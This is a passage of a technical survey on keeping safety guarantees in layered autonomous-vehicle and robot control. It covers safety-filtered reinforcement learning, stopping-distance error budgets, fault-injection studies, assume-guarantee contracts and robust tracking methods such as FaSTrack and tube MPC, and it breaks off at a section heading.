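*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not reduce the performance that training can eventually reach. The proof requires a perfect filter, which blocks every command that would take the system out of the recoverable set and changes no others. Such a filter doesn't change the commands of the best safe policy, meaning the best policy that never breaks the constraint, so training can still find it. Any policy that training finds is safe when run through the filter, so the best achievable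 reward with the filter equals that of the best safe policy.

The result also requires that training starts in the recoverable set, that the environment and filter do not change, and that the same filter stays in place after training. It does not establish how long training will take. Many practical filters are not perfect in this sense, so some loss of performance may remain. In the braking example, a filter with *α* = 0.5 makes a vehicle brake 20 m from the obstacle, although it could safely hold its speed a little longer.

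Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car on two tasks, repeating each run with five random seeds. One filter accepted a command only if a simulation showed that the car could still stop safely afterwards, and it allowed no violations during training. A less reliable filter, which used a neural network to estimate safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two methods that trained without a filter. With either filter, the policies earned at least as much reward as the policies from those two methods.

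Adding the filter only after training can work badly. Wu and colleagues had two simulated four-legged robots play a game in which an attacker tries to reach a line and a defender tries to stop it. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They used four methods to train policies without a filter, then tested the policies with and without one.

| Training method | Won, no filter | Won, filter added | Safe, no filter | Safe, filter added |
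|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the game after a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Limit on expected violations | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Adaptive penalty | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |

The "safe" columns give the share of games without a violation. Three of the four policies won less often with the filter. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the filter repeatedly interrupting policies that keep proposing unsafe actions. The policy they trained with the filter won 77.5% of its games and was safe in 87.9%. In a second game, where both robots attack, adding a filter raised some win rates and lowered others, by at most 7.4 percentage points, but the policy trained with the filter again won most often.

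The learned filter was also far from perfect, with violations in 12% of games. On a real robot playing against a person, the policy trained with the filter succeeded in seven of ten trials in each role, more than any of the other four policies. But the other four ran without a filter in the physical trials, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training with a filter from the effect of having one during the trials.

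A policy trained this way may come to depend on the filter. If the policy requests 1 m/s² at 15 m from the obstacle and the filter changes this to −3.75 m/s², the policy earns the same reward as if it had requested −3.75 m/s² itself, so the reward does not train it to brake. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents and tested them with runtime assurance on and off in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They concluded that training with runtime assurance always carries a risk of dependence.

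When Hamilton and colleagues repeated earlier comparisons of safe training methods under fair conditions, almost all the reported improvements disappeared, which is a reason for caution about claims in this field. Wu and colleagues avoided some sources of unfair comparison by using the same algorithm, network and training schedule for every method.

A planner can depend heavily on its safety layer. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes policies that choose both a command and how long to hold it. Policies trained with a safety layer, called runtime assurance, could hold commands for longer and needed fewer control steps than policies trained without it. But when the researchers fixed the holding time for a pendulum, the safety layer intervened on 80.6% of steps, so it was doing most of the controlling.

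One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes a command. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results by making the penalty proportional to the square of the correction. In the braking example, the correction is 4.75 m/s², so the penalty is about 22.6 times the weight the developers choose. The policy now gets a higher reward if it commands the braking itself. The researchers caution that the penalty doesn't guarantee that the policy will always propose safe commands.

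*FAITH* (2026) instead leaves the safety penalty out of the task reward, so that safety does not compete with performance, and trains the filter alongside the policy. It keeps earlier unsafe examples in the training data so that the filter does not forget them as the policy changes. The optimality proof by Oh and colleagues assumes a fixed filter, so it does not directly cover the period when the filter and policy are both changing.

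A policy's dependence on the safety filter does little harm while the filter works, but it becomes dangerous when the filter fails, or when someone switches the filter off or reuses the policy on another vehicle. A team can measure the risk by running the policy in simulation with the filter off. Until then, its safety case should not count the policy and the filter as two independent protections.

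## Why is it hard to trace a constraint from plan to actuator?

A planner can respect a safety constraint and the vehicle can still violate it, because other programs turn the plan into braking. Each program has its own version of the constraint, written in different variables. To trace the constraint, engineers have to show that meeting all of these versions ensures the vehicle stops in time.

### One constraint in five forms

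Suppose a delivery van must always be able to stop before it hits an obstacle. This requirement applies at every speed and load and on every road surface, but a computer can't run it as written.

In the decision-making layer, the constraint becomes a logical rule, such as "if the lane ahead is blocked, stop". The rule needs a yes-or-no answer, so an engineer has to choose how near an obstacle must be for the lane to count as blocked. A threshold of 12 m is enough for a van travelling at 10 m/s with brakes that deliver 5 m/s². At 15 m/s, the van needs 22.5 m to stop, so the rule triggers too late.

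The trajectory planner turns the rule into a region of permitted positions and speeds. It can require every waypoint to satisfy *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*), which brings speed back into the constraint. But the planner now treats the obstacle's edges as definite and the braking rate *a* as fixed, and it checks the constraint only at the waypoints.

The controller receives the waypoints but no information about the obstacle, so the constraint becomes an error bound, such as staying within 0.3 m of the plan. The controller treats a 0.3 m error the same on an empty road as beside a parked lorry.

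At the brakes, the constraint becomes a torque. To slow a 1,500 kg van at 5 m/s², the road must push back on the tyres with 7,500 N, which takes 2,250 N·m of torque on wheels with a radius of 0.3 m. With 300 kg of parcels on board, the same torque slows the van at only 4.2 m/s², and the van needs 12 m to stop. A controller that measures the van's speed can request more torque, but only up to the limits of the brakes and the tyres' grip.

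*Txt2Sce* (2025), which generates simulated driving tests from written reports, found a failure of this kind in Autoware. On wet, slippery roads, Autoware sometimes kept issuing commands while the vehicle stood still. The commands required more force than the tyres could transmit, and the control software did not adequately check whether the vehicle could carry them out.

### Splitting one problem into layers

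Matni and colleagues offer a systematic way to look for these losses. They write the whole task as one mathematical problem and give each layer its own copy of the variables. They then relax the requirement that the copies agree, so that each layer can solve its part separately. Any of these relaxations can cause a guarantee to be lost.

Their example is a small robot in a square arena, where both coordinates run from −1 to 1. The robot must visit a circle of radius 0.1 at the centre and then the top right corner, where both coordinates are at least 0.9. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, the task is

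*φ* = F(*X*₁ ∧ F *X*₂).

F means "eventually", *X*₁ is the circle and *X*₂ is the corner. The whole problem is to find commands *u* for which the robot's motion satisfies *φ* and, at every moment,

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *u*), *x* ∈ *X*, *u* ∈ *U*.

Here *x* is the robot's position and heading, *X* contains the states allowed inside the arena, and *U* contains the commands the motors can carry out. A solution would complete the task safely, but the problem mixes logical choices with continuous motion and is too hard to solve in one piece.

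The decision-making layer gets a simplified copy of the robot's position, a cell *s* in a 14-by-14 grid, and chooses a sequence of moves up, down, left or right that satisfies *φ*. In the full problem, the robot's real position must lie in the chosen cell at each step. The relaxed version drops this condition and assumes that the robot can carry out any sequence of moves. But the robot can't slide sideways, so it has to turn before moving in a new direction, and the grid doesn't represent the time this takes.

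The trajectory planner has another copy, the reference trajectory *r*. The full problem requires *r* to equal the robot's real state at every planning step, but the relaxed version requires this only at the start. The planner also treats the robot as a point that can move in any direction, so its path may include turns that the robot can't follow exactly. To allow for this, Matni and colleagues assume that the controller keeps each coordinate within 0.05 of the plan, and they tighten the planner's constraints to keep the plan between −0.95 and 0.95.

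The controller minimises the difference between *r* and the real state. Its problem doesn't include the arena's boundary, because the planner has already accounted for it. Matni and colleagues call this a "best-effort" tracking controller and note that such controllers typically have no guaranteed error bound. If the plan runs along 0.95 and the error reaches 0.08, the robot leaves the arena even though each layer has solved its own problem correctly.

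Tightening also shrinks the area where the plan can end. The corner region extends from 0.9 to 1 in each coordinate. With a possible error of 0.05, the plan can guarantee that the robot ends inside the region only if the plan itself ends at exactly 0.95 in both coordinates. With a possible error of 0.06, no plan could guarantee it.

Layered control is common in aircraft, power grids and the internet, but Matni and colleagues argue that it lacks a coherent theory of analysis and design. Engineers have no quantitative tools for deciding how many layers to use or what information they should exchange. The framework doesn't fill this gap by itself. Its derivation assumes exact equations of motion and no disturbances to the robot, and Matni and colleagues describe uncertainty in layered systems as an important open problem. They suggest assume-guarantee contracts, in which each component guarantees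 something if its surroundings meet stated assumptions, as one promising approach.

### An error budget for the stopping distance

Engineers can compare the losses more easily by expressing each one as a distance. At 10 m/s, with brakes that deliver 5 m/s², the ideal stopping distance is 10 m. Suppose the brakes act 0.2 seconds after an obstacle comes into view. The obstacle may be 0.5 m nearer than measured, the controller may overshoot the plan by 0.3 m, and the brakes may deliver only 4 m/s² on a wet road.

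| Term | Distance | Who can supply the figure | Impact speed if nobody allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal stopping distance | 10.0 m | Planning team | |
| Delay of 0.2 s | 2.0 m | No single team | 4.0 m/s |
| Position error | 0.5 m | Perception and localization teams | 2.0 m/s |
| Tracking error | 0.3 m | Control team | 1.5 m/s |
| Braking at 4 instead of 5 m/s² | 2.5 m | Brake and tyre engineers | 4.5 m/s |
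| Total | 15.3 m | | |

The last column assumes that the van allows for all the other terms and that all the errors take their worst values. Leaving out 0.3 m still causes an impact at 1.5 m/s, because a braking vehicle loses most of its speed in the last few metres.

The delay is the hardest term to assign because it includes the time taken by the sensors, perception, prediction, planning, control and the brakes. Unless someone is responsible for the total, it can exceed 0.2 seconds even when every team meets its own target.

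Two layers can also add the same margin. If the perception team enlarges every obstacle by 0.5 m and the planning team adds 0.5 m for the same error, the van stops half a metre early. This does little harm on an open road but may prevent the van from passing through a narrow gap. Double-counting the wet road has a larger effect. If the planner already assumes braking at 4 m/s² and the decision-making layer adds another 25% to the braking distance, the total rises from 15.3 m to about 18.4 m. Engineers who find the van too conservative may then remove a margin. If both teams remove theirs, each expecting the other to keep it, nobody allows for the wet road and the van can hit the obstacle at 4.5 m/s.

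A fixed buffer doesn't account for these differences. The delay term grows in proportion to speed and the braking term with its square, so the errors add 5.3 m at 10 m/s but 14.8 m at 20 m/s, where the ideal distance is 40 m. A van that kept the 5.3 m buffer at 20 m/s would hit the obstacle at about 8.7 m/s.

*VAP* (Wan, Gan and colleagues, 2024) describes a real vehicle that travels at 5.6 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s² and takes 164 milliseconds on average to compute a response. Wan, Gan and colleagues conclude that it can avoid objects at least 5 m away. The vehicle travels 4.84 m during the average delay and braking, which leaves 16 cm for position error, tracking error and any delay longer than the average.

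The tracking term is easier to measure. Ishii used a theorem prover to show that a simplified model of Autoware's controller brings the vehicle close to its target position and speed, as long as each command meets certain conditions. Ishii then recorded Autoware's behaviour in two simulators and checked whether it met those conditions. The vehicle came within roughly 0.2 to 0.4 m of its target position and 0.8 m/s of its target speed. The position error is consistent with the 0.3 m in the budget, but the budget has no term for speed error. A van travelling at 10.8 m/s instead of 10 m/s would need another 2.2 m to stop. Ishii tested only a simple drive from one point to another, so a harder manoeuvre could produce larger errors.

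Learned components make a reliable error bound harder to obtain. In *Safely Integrating Perception, Planning, and Control for Robust Learning-Based Robot Autonomy*, Chou warns that errors propagate and accumulate through the connections between these components. Chou's method estimates how wrong the learned models can be near their training data, then calculates a limit on tracking error that the planner can use. So far, the results with learned perception come from simulation.

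Adding up the worst cases is cautious because they will rarely all occur together. But some can share a cause. Heavy rain, for example, makes the road slippery and can also make it harder to measure the distance to an obstacle.

### Gaps between checks

Planners usually check a constraint only at the instants for which they calculate a position. If a drone 0.3 m across flies at 10 m/s and its planner checks the path every 0.1 seconds, the checked positions are 1 m apart. This leaves 0.7 m unchecked between them, where a branch 0.1 m thick could fit.

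Matni and colleagues note that a controller tracking such a plan is not guaranteed to be safe between the planner's samples. They therefore also put the constraint in the fast controller, as a control barrier function. In their test, ANYmal, a four-legged robot, walked across stepping stones. With the constraint in both the planner and the controller, it took 140 steps without missing a stone. It missed five times with the constraint only in the controller and six times with it only in the planner. If those two trials were also about 140 steps long, the robot missed about one step in 25. The test suggests that repeating a constraint in two layers can be useful when each layer prevents violations that the other would miss, unlike adding the same error margin twice.

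Delays also build up between programs that run on separate schedules. Suppose perception runs every 0.05 seconds, prediction and planning each run every 0.1 seconds, and the controller runs every 0.03 seconds. If each program just misses the latest output of the one before, the data wait up to 0.28 seconds in total. Even without computing time, that exceeds the 0.2 seconds in the budget. Real stacks have many more connections. A typical Autoware driving scenario involves around 80 interconnected programs, according to *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Design Space Exploration in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), and even automated valet parking uses about 30.

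A program may also fail to finish on time. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues explain in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that computing times on modern processors vary widely, with rare but very long delays. Engineers often respond with a rule of thumb, such as leaving a 50% buffer in processor use, without working out where the vehicle would become unsafe.

When a controller misses its deadline, the software can either hold the last command or set the command to zero, and neither is always safer. If a van at 10 m/s has to start braking and the last command was to accelerate at 2 m/s², holding that command for one missed 0.1-second update makes the stopping distance about 0.4 m longer than setting it to zero. If the van is already braking, holding the command does no harm, but setting it to zero releases the brakes.

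Xu and colleagues describe limits that allow some missed deadlines, such as requiring at least four of every five consecutive updates to arrive on time. If the van releases its brakes whenever an update is missing, it could need 13 m instead of 10 m to stop from 10 m/s, even though the controller meets this limit. Xu and colleagues therefore measure how far missed deadlines can push the vehicle from its ideal trajectory, and engineers can include that distance in the budget.

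A late message can stall a program permanently. *Txt2Sce* found that in complicated scenarios, Autoware's control programs could start before a path was available and then wait forever, because nothing monitored for a late path or restarted them.

### When there are no layers to inspect

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes end-to-end systems as simpler than modular ones but calls their lack of interpretability a significant challenge. In a modular stack, an engineer can compare an obstacle's measured distance with its true distance, then check the planned speed and the brake command. An end-to-end model may never produce a distance. If it brakes too late, the engineer can't tell from the output alone whether it failed to detect the obstacle or detected it and responded incorrectly.

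Engineers can still measure the whole vehicle's stopping distance, and a separate monitor can check the commands against its own sensor data. They can also train the network to output a list of objects as well as a trajectory, but a correct list doesn't prove the network used it to choose the trajectory.

A system with intermediate outputs still needs to be tested as a whole. *Argus* (2025), which proposes a way to monitor end-to-end driving systems for hazards, cites a warning that testing components in isolation can miss how errors propagate.

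### How faults travel through the stack

Researchers study how errors spread through a system by deliberately introducing faults. Wan and colleagues simulated bit flips, in which radiation or a temperature change turns a 0 in a processor into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. They measured how often an error in one Autoware program affected the stack's final output. Errors did so 20.3% of the time in the program that steers along the path, but 70.8% and 80.2% of the time in two programs closer to the actuators. Perception and localization were more robust.

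In *MAVFI*, Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in a simulated drone. They flew it 100 times for each program they tested, introducing one bit flip per flight. Faults in planning and control lengthened flights by up to 57.3% and lowered the success rate by up to 8%. Faults in the drone's obstacle map had little effect, because one wrong cell was surrounded by correct ones. The collision-checking program was more sensitive to faults, even though it was part of perception.

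A changed output doesn't necessarily cause a crash. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) tested driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu and found no safety hazard in 5,000 random experiments. Only 1.93% of single-bit faults led to wrong actuator commands, and the software recovered every time. The paper explains that the software soon recalculates its commands from new data, that filters smooth out brief errors, and that many driving scenes leave room for a mistake.

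They then used a statistical model to search 98,400 possible faults for ones that would occur at the worst moments. The search took less than four hours and selected 561 faults, of which 460 caused hazards when tested. If the random experiments had drawn from the same list, they should have found about 23 hazards, so the two sets of faults probably differed. The dangerous faults were concentrated in 68 of 7,200 scenes. In one, another car changed lanes and cut the vehicle's spare stopping distance from 20 m to 2 m just before a fault increased the throttle, which might have done no harm a few seconds earlier.

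*A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) represents this recovery with a formula. An upstream error at time *t*₀ raises the rate of errors in the next module by

*α* e^(−*β*(*t* − *t*₀)).

In this formula, *α* measures how strongly the error propagates, and *β* measures how quickly its effect fades as new data arrive. If *β* is 7 per second, the effect halves about every 0.1 seconds.

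The effect of a lasting fault may not fade in this way. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) altered the data that perception passed to control as a simulated car crossed a junction without traffic lights. Some faults were intermittent and others permanent. The normal odds of a collision were roughly one in 100, and across 18,356 runs the faults raised them to 3.09 times that level. The faults also reduced the average minimum distance to other vehicles from 8.62 m to 7.02 m. Missed objects raised the odds of a collision the most, to 5.20 times the normal level, while delayed data raised them to 1.81 times. The control software was deliberately simple, so a more capable planner might cope better.

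These results are consistent with the studies that found perception robust. A bit flip may corrupt part of one camera frame, whereas a missed vehicle can stay undetected until it is too late to brake.

*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) tested lost camera frames on real driving computers connected to a simulator. The table shows how often the vehicle completed its task as the share of lost frames rose.

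| Software and task | 1% lost | 2% lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, following a vehicle | 99.58% | 99.58% | 97.92% | 94.16% |
| Modular, sharp turn | 100.00% | 99.58% | 96.25% | 88.75% |
| Modular, overtaking | 97.08% | 87.50% | 73.75% | 54.58% |
| End-to-end, lane following | 100.00% | 100.00% | 94.16% | 90.33% |
| End-to-end, sharp turn | 98.39% | 98.39% | 92.58% | 84.60% |

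Lost frames are particularly troublesome because new data normally correct earlier errors. Their effect also depends on the task. Losing 10% of frames barely affected the modular software when it followed another vehicle, but with the same loss it failed almost half of its overtaking attempts. A timing limit based on following would be too loose for overtaking. The results are weaker evidence about which architecture is better, because the end-to-end model was a simple network designed for lane keeping.

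Tracing a crash back to its cause is harder than introducing a known fault. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that small upstream failures often appear only later in the stack. Most modules run in every scenario, so a record of which code ran before a failure doesn't isolate the fault. A log of the terms in the error budget would give engineers a better starting point. If it showed that the brakes acted after 0.35 seconds when the budget allowed 0.2, they could look for the missing 1.5 m in the stack's timing before changing the planner.

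## How can each layer be designed to keep a guarantee for the next?

An error budget is useful only if its figures stay accurate. Engineers can turn each figure into a commitment by writing an assume-guarantee contract for each layer. The contract states what the layer guarantees and under what conditions.

### A contract between two layers

Suppose a delivery robot has a planner and a tracking controller. The planner's contract assumes that the map shows every obstacle in the right place. It guarantees a path that keeps the robot's body at least 0.8 m from every obstacle and has no sudden change in velocity greater than 2.4 m/s. The tracking controller's contract assumes that the path stays within that limit and that the wheels can speed up or slow down the robot at 4.8 m/s². It guarantees that the robot stays within 0.3 m of the path.

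Together, the contracts keep the robot at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 m from every obstacle. The control team can replace its software without consulting the planning team, as long as the new version also stays within 0.3 m.

Formally, a contract is a pair (*A*, *G*) of assumptions and guarantees. A component satisfies it if *G* holds in every environment where *A* holds. Mazo, Compton and colleagues (2024), in *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures*, use a standard rule for combining contracts. The rule first rewrites each guarantee as "*G* or not *A*", which leaves the contract's meaning unchanged. The combined contract then has

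assumptions (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂) and guarantees *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂.

The formula for the assumptions requires both sets of assumptions to hold whenever both guarantees hold. The robot's velocity limit therefore no longer has to be assumed, because the planner already guarantees it. The remaining assumptions are that the map is correct and that there is enough grip, and neither team can ensure these alone.

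When two layers' contracts depend on each other, both guarantees can fail without either layer breaking its contract. Suppose the planner's contract also assumed that the robot was within 0.3 m of the path. If the robot strayed just as the planner issued an impossible path, each layer's assumption would have failed, so neither would have broken its contract. Engineers can prevent this by requiring the robot to start within 0.3 m of the path and by making each guarantee depend only on what the other layer did one step earlier.

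### When the robot reaches ice

On ice, the wheels might deliver only 1.2 m/s². The tracking controller's assumption is then false, so "*G* or not *A*" is true whatever the robot does. The robot could slide into a wall without either layer breaking its contract. An investigator could use the contracts to find the failed assumption, but the contracts don't specify how the robot should behave on ice.

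The team can write another contract for ice, perhaps with a lower speed limit. The robot then has to detect which contract applies. *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) describes monitors that could help. It models a car that brakes at a rate *B*, which disturbances can weaken by up to *d*ₘₐₓ. The car may accelerate only if it could still stop before an obstacle after its reaction time, even with the weakened brakes. A theorem prover can prove that such a car never reaches the obstacle, and the ModelPlex tool turns the model behind the proof into a check on the car's measured motion.

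If *B* is 4.8 m/s² and *d*ₘₐₓ is 0.8 m/s², the robot should lose at least 0.4 m/s in the first 0.1 seconds of braking. On ice it loses only 0.12 m/s, so the monitor detects that the model no longer fits, but only after the robot has started sliding.

Fulton and Platzer use these monitors to restrict a learned policy to actions that the proof covers. When measurements no longer match the model's predictions, the basic version of their method lets the policy choose any action. A refined version rewards the policy for reducing the mismatch, which in experiments quickly brought the system back to states that the proof covers. Until then, the safety guarantee holds only if the deviation from the model has a known limit.

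They also propose running several models at once and enforcing the limits of every model that the data have not ruled out. A robot with one model for dry ground and another for ice would drive as if on ice until it had evidence of grip. At 1.2 m/s, it would leave 0.6 m to stop instead of 0.15 m. It would drive more slowly on dry ground, but it would already be leaving enough room to stop when it reached the ice.

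### From named places to motor torques

The planner and tracking controller both describe the robot by its position, but the decision-making layer may use only the names of places, and the motors need continuously changing torques. Mazo and colleagues connect these descriptions with three maps. Suppose a robot leaves a base that ends 1 m along a corridor and enters a recharging area.

| Map | What it produces | What the result can stand for |
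|---|---|---|
| Sampler | 0.2, 0.7, 1.3, 1.8 m | Every motion within a distance *δ* of the straight lines between these positions |
| Quantizer | Base, base, recharge, recharge | Every list of positions in these regions |
| Eventifier | Base, recharge | Every list that visits these regions in this order and takes no more than a set number of steps to change region |

Each map discards information, so one description at a higher layer stands for many possible motions below. Mazo and colleagues use two relations to ensure that a property proved for the simpler model also applies to the vehicle. In a simulation relation, every move of the lower layer has a matching move in the simpler model, so the model leaves out nothing that the vehicle might do. In an alternating simulation relation, the lower layer can carry out every command in the simpler model and get a matching result. The grid in Matni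 and colleagues' decomposition did not satisfy the second relation because it allowed moves without checking whether the robot could make them.

The contract for layer *i* has the form

*A*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ₋₁ ∧ *P*ᵢ₊₁ and *G*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ ∧ *P*ᵢ.

Each layer relies on *M*ᵢ₋₁, the simplified model that the layer below provides, and *P*ᵢ₊₁, a property of the signals from the layer above. In return, it provides its own simplified model *M*ᵢ and a property *P*ᵢ of its signals. Mazo and colleagues' main theorem combines all these contracts into one, whose only assumption is that the equations of motion at the bottom are correct. Each property still holds after being mapped down and back up, though sometimes in a looser form, with positions off by up to *δ*.

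Their example is a vehicle with two driven wheels. Its task, in linear temporal logic, is

□◇base ∧ □(base ⇒ ○(¬base U gather)) ∧ □(base ⇒ ○(¬base U recharge)) ∧ □¬danger.

Here □ means "always", ◇ "eventually", ○ "next" and U "until". The vehicle must keep returning to its base, visit a gathering area and a recharging area between returns, and never enter a danger area.

The top layer divides the map into cells and chooses the order in which to visit them. Its solution repeats the sequence base, recharge, gather, recharge. The middle layer plans each move between cells with model predictive control, treating the vehicle as a point whose velocity can change only at fixed time steps. It must finish each move within 30 steps.

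The top layer may use a move only if the planner can always complete it. To check this, the designers calculate, for each cell, a set of states (positions and velocities) from which the point can stay in the cell. They allow a move from one cell to another only if the planner can get from every state in the first cell's set to some state in the second's. The planner also stays at least *δ* inside the outer boundary of the two cells, to leave room for error in the layer below.

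The bottom layer rounds off the corners of the planned path because a real vehicle can't change velocity instantly. If *T* is the planner's time step and Δ*v* is the largest change in velocity at each step, the rounded path stays within

*δ* = (3/32)*T*Δ*v*

of the planned one along each coordinate. With a step of 1 second and changes of up to 0.5 m/s, *δ* is about 4.7 cm. Doubling the permitted change in velocity would double *δ*, which is why the planner has to guarantee a limit. One equation in the paper gives 3/16 instead of 3/32, which would be safe but twice as cautious.

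This *δ* covers only the rounding of corners. The model contains no disturbances, so the bottom controller follows its rounded path exactly. On a real vehicle, wind or a slippery floor would break the theorem's one remaining assumption.

### Computing the tracking error

A more realistic contract needs an error bound that allows for disturbances. Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FaSTrack*, calculate one by treating the planner and the vehicle as opponents in a chase. The planner uses a simple model, such as a point that can move in any direction. In the calculation, the point tries to get as far as possible from the vehicle, disturbances push in the worst direction, and the vehicle tries to keep up. If *r* is the vehicle's state relative to the point, the greatest distance that can ever separate them is

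*V*(*r*) = max over the point's moves and the disturbances, min over the vehicle's commands, of the largest distance over time.

The smallest value of *V* is the tracking error bound. Engineers calculate it before the vehicle moves and enlarge every obstacle by that amount. Any planner that respects the simple model can then plan around the enlarged obstacles. The calculation also produces a controller that keeps the vehicle within the bound, though the vehicle can use another controller until it nears the bound.

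Suppose the vehicle and the planner's point move along a straight line. The point can move at up to *w* in either direction and reverse instantly, while the vehicle can accelerate or brake at up to *a*. With no disturbances, the bound is *w*²/*a*. At 1.2 m/s and 4.8 m/s², this gives the 0.3 m in the delivery robot's contract. In the worst case, the vehicle is 0.3 m behind the point and has just matched its speed when the point reverses. The vehicle needs half a second to match the new velocity, and by then it is 0.3 m away on the other side.

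On ice, with only 1.2 m/s² available, the bound grows to 1.2 m, so a path 0.8 m from a wall is no longer safe. If the planner halves the speed to 0.6 m/s, the bound returns to 0.3 m, so the contract for ice needs a speed limit of 0.6 m/s.

*FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to a simulated car with five state variables: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. The bound on tracking error was 0.065 in the simulation's units of distance, and the error stayed below 0.05 while the car used the tracking controller calculated in advance. Planning took about 66 milliseconds per update and the tracking command about 2 milliseconds, but the advance calculation took about 23 hours and 2 GB of memory.

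That calculation used a grid of about 55 million points. A sixth variable with 40 grid values would multiply the computing time by at least 40, to more than five weeks. Chen and colleagues describe five variables as the practical limit for this method. Some models can be split into smaller parts, and Herbert and colleagues did this for a quadrotor with ten variables. Its bound was 0.81 m in each direction for planned speeds of up to 0.5 m/s along each axis and wind of up to 0.1 m/s.

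Funnels reduce the calculation by covering only a fixed set of manoeuvres. A funnel is a region around a planned manoeuvre that the vehicle cannot leave, provided it starts inside and disturbances stay within their assumed limits. *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (Majumdar and Tedrake, 2016) describes a method for calculating a library of funnels in advance. During flight, the software looks for a sequence of funnels that avoids obstacles and in which each funnel leads into the next.

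The width of a funnel can change which manoeuvre looks safer. Majumdar and Tedrake describe a drone that could roll sharply and pass the trees with plenty of room, or fly straight and pass close to them. When the planner considers wind, flying straight looks safer, because wind disturbs the roll much more. If no funnel clears the trees, a drone that can hover should do so.

To calculate a funnel, the software has to prove that certain polynomials are never negative, which it does by writing them as sums of squares. For example, *x*² − 2*x* + 2 equals (*x* − 1)² + 1, so it can't be negative. For a polynomial of degree four in 12 variables, the software searches for a matrix with 91 rows and columns, whereas a grid with 40 values for each variable would need more than 10¹⁹ points. A real funnel needs several such matrices, often larger ones, so the software still calculates it before the flight.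 Majumdar and Tedrake tested their method indoors on a small fixed-wing aeroplane that avoided obstacles at about 12 mph (5.4 m/s). A motion-capture system measured its position.

Tube-based model predictive control combines a planner that ignores disturbances with a second controller that pulls the vehicle back towards the plan. *Robust, High-Rate Trajectory Tracking on Insect-Scale Soft-Actuated Aerial Robots* (2022) defines the tube as a region around the plan that the vehicle will not leave if it starts inside and disturbances stay within an assumed range. The planner keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles and reserves some motor power for the second controller.

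Suppose this controller removes 40% of the error at each step and disturbances add up to 0.12 m. The largest possible error *e* then satisfies *e* = 0.6*e* + 0.12, so *e* = 0.3 m. If the robot starts exactly on the path, its error can reach 0.12 m after one step and about 0.19 m after two. *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2019) gives the continuous version,

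*s*(*τ*) = *w̄*(1 − e^(−*ρτ*))/*ρ*.

Here *s* is the tube's size after time *τ*, *w̄* is the greatest rate at which disturbances add error, and *ρ* is the rate at which the controller removes it.

In *Tube-Certified Trajectory Tracking for Nonlinear Systems With Robust Control Contraction Metrics* (2021), an improved calculation produced a narrower tube, the region around the planned path where a quadrotor is guaranteed to stay if disturbances don't exceed an assumed size. The narrower tube let the planner find a route that took 9.68 seconds, compared with 13.92 seconds for an older method's wider tube. When disturbances in the same tests were up to six times the assumed size, the quadrotor's error exceeded the calculated bound.

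The planner solves much the same optimisation problem as it would without a tube, so most of the extra computing happens in advance. Chen and colleagues combined model predictive control with an error bound that grows over the length of the plan. For a quadrotor model with eight variables, the advance calculation took about 30 hours and 17 GB. Each plan then took 0.37 seconds on average to compute on a laptop, and the planner replanned every 0.8 seconds. The quadrotor finished in 13.4 seconds, compared with 14.6 seconds when the planner used the largest bound throughout.

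Sometimes engineers can't find a valid tube. *Closed-loop Performance Optimization of Model Predictive Control with Robustness Guarantees* (2024) reports that an existing tube method had no solution in one example. In another, the researchers had to cut the uncertainty in the model from ±20% to ±11.5% and remove the noise before the method would work. If a team did this for a real vehicle, the guarantee would assume less uncertainty and noise than the vehicle actually faces.

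### Building a controller from its specification

Mazo and colleagues describe temporal-logic synthesis for their top layer, in which an algorithm constructs the controller from its specification. Engineers usually write a controller first and then check whether it meets the specification.

The algorithm first turns the task into an automaton, a diagram of what the robot has to remember. In the vehicle example, the robot has to remember whether it has gathered and whether it has recharged since leaving its base, which gives four combinations. The algorithm then pairs each combination with every possible state of the robot.

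Next, the algorithm works backwards from the states in which the robot arrives at its base with both jobs done. It marks these states, then marks every state from which some command leads to a marked state whatever the outcome, and repeats this until it finds no more. Because the task never ends, the algorithm also checks that the robot can succeed again after each return to base. If the starting state remains unmarked, no controller can meet the specification in that model. The team learns this before anyone has written the controller, and can change the task, the map or the robot.

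The amount of computation depends on the number of states, which multiplies with each detail added to the model. The table starts with a 14-by-14 grid, like the one in Matni and colleagues' example.

| What the model includes | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Robot's cell | 196 |
| And 16 possible headings | 3,136 |
| And 10 possible speeds | 31,360 |
| And four combinations of completed jobs | 125,440 |
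| And the cell of one pedestrian | About 24.6 million |
| And the cell of a second pedestrian | About 4.8 billion |

A longer specification can also make the automaton much larger. In the worst case, its size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially.

Contracts keep the problem manageable by keeping details that lower layers handle out of the top layer. In Mazo and colleagues' example, the top layer can work with cells alone because the planner guarantees every permitted move, whatever the vehicle's exact position and velocity within the protected set. The resulting controller is also simple, since it chooses the next cell based only on the current one.

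### People, perception and narrow doors

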